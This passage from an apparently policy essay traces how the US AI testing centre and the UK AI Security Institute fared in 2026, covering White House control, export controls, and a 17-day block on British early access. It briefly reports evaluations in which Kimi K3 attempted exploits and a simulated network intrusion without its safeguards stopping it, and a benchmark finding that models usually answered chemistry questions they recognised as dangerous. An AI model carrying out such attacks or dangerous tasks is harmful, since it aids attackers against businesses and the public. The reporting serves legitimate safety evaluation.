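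Trump may have left the centre out because it leads unclassified evaluations and he wanted a classified process. The centre also kept some influence. Later in June, Fall held technical meetings in Washington during a dispute over Anthropic's models, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House committee approved a bill the same month to put the centre into law and authorise its funding. Unlike Biden's institute, a centre established by statute would not depend on each new president's support.

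The White House has since moved closer to running the centre itself. Lutnick had invited Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to help manage it. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Critics told the Associated Press they feared political interference with the centre's findings. Others thought the centre might gain prominence and money.

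The Associated Press also reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and that Congress began asking why in August. The first claim is too strong if it means all research, because NIST's list shows that the centre has since published guidance on responding to incidents and a draft on measuring how much AI helps people with dangerous tasks. But every model singled out for assessment on that list since the start of 2025 is Chinese. Public reports on American models, like those on Claude and o1 in 2024, seem to be missing.

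The centre makes up for its small budget partly by working with companies. In October 2026 Scale AI, which builds tests for AI models, released a set of 600 chemistry questions that it developed with the centre. The government chose the subject, and Scale did much of the work. The questions could help with either legitimate or harmful work, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Scale tested about 30 models and found that they usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous.

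### The joint test of a Chinese model

On 23 July 2026, three days after news of Fall's resignation, the two institutes published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot had released the model only a week earlier, on 16 July, and planned to let anyone download it by 27 July.

Testers asked Kimi K3 to write programs that would exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser (CAISI, 2026). The model never took full control of the target, whereas the most capable models did so in 20 of the 41 cases on average.

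They then asked Kimi K3 to attack a simulated company network, in a sequence of 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Its safeguards did not prevent it from trying. On average it reached step 17, while the best American models reached between steps 28 and 29. But it completed the attack in one of ten attempts, so it could probably break into a small, badly defended business if someone told it to and gave it a way in.

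The testers called these results preliminary, and the simulated network had no defenders. But the institutes still produced a joint report within a week, although the American one had no permanent head at the time. Neither government had authority over Moonshot, so the Americans' jurisdiction did not help here. The British gained a partner that shared the work and put its name to the findings.

### Seventeen days without access

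Two months later, on 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute until American agencies had examined them. According to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, an official said this was "because they're American companies" and described it as the policy for every new frontier model.

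Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the British institute, saying it was available only to some American organisations. Two days before Politico's report, OpenAI and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026) notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the British institute.

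The British institute's agreements with both companies were voluntary, and a company had far more to fear from the American government than from the British one. In June Lutnick had imposed export controls on Anthropic, showing how quickly the American government could restrict a developer's foreign business.

By 11 October the White House had told developers they could again give Britain early access, according to the Telegraph's account in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days between the first report of the request and this reversal. Neither government has publicly explained what caused it.

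The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which Cairncross runs. Lutnick had also invited him and another White House official to help manage the American centre. That makes it hard to treat the centre as a friendly partner with no part in the decision. But there is no evidence that its staff, who had just tested Kimi K3 with the British, wanted to cut them off.

### Whether a second institute cost Britain its role

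Raimondo's announcement at Bletchley Park ended the already poor prospect of Britain testing models for everyone. Testing whether a model could help someone make nuclear or biological weapons draws on some of a government's most closely guarded secrets, and Washington was never likely to leave that work to another country, even a close ally. Biden's order also directed NIST to develop tests and guidance, whatever the new body was called. Without the announcement, Britain might have been the only country with a safety institute for a few more months.

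The record only partly supports the argument that Britain gained because its new partner had jurisdiction over the companies. Anthropic gave the British institute early access to a model before signing any agreement with the American one, so British testers did not need Washington's help to get it. When the White House did use its influence over the companies, in September 2026, it did so to keep the British out.

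That power would have existed without an American institute. A president who wanted his own officials to see models first could have asked the intelligence agencies to examine them. The institute made such a request easier to justify, because the United States could say it had its own testers. But without the institute, Britain would have had no counterpart in Washington to exchange results with in 2024, and no partner in publishing the tests of Claude, o1 and Kimi K3.

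A more convincing claim, though hard to prove, is that America's decision helped make the British institute a model for others. A lone British institute might have looked like one prime minister's project. Once the United States had one too, other governments could expect to find partners if they set up their own, and the two countries had promised in their memorandum to look for more partners. But Singapore had agreed to work with Britain before any of this had time to take effect, and some other countries would probably have set up institutes anyway.

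By late 2026 the British institute had more money than the American one, more stable government support, and software that both institutes used. It was closer to being the hub some British officials had hoped for than seemed likely at the time of the Bletchley Park summit. This was partly because of British spending and partly because of Trump's neglect of the American centre, which he or Congress could reverse in a single budget.

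The British institute's access to models is less secure than its budget. Even a British law would be hard to enforce against an American company whose own government had told it to wait. Cavanaugh and Camilleri therefore want the institute to depend less on early access to models. They suggest that it help build up Britain's private testing industry and do more research on subjects such as how to trace what AI agents have done, since it could do useful work in these areas without permission from Washington.
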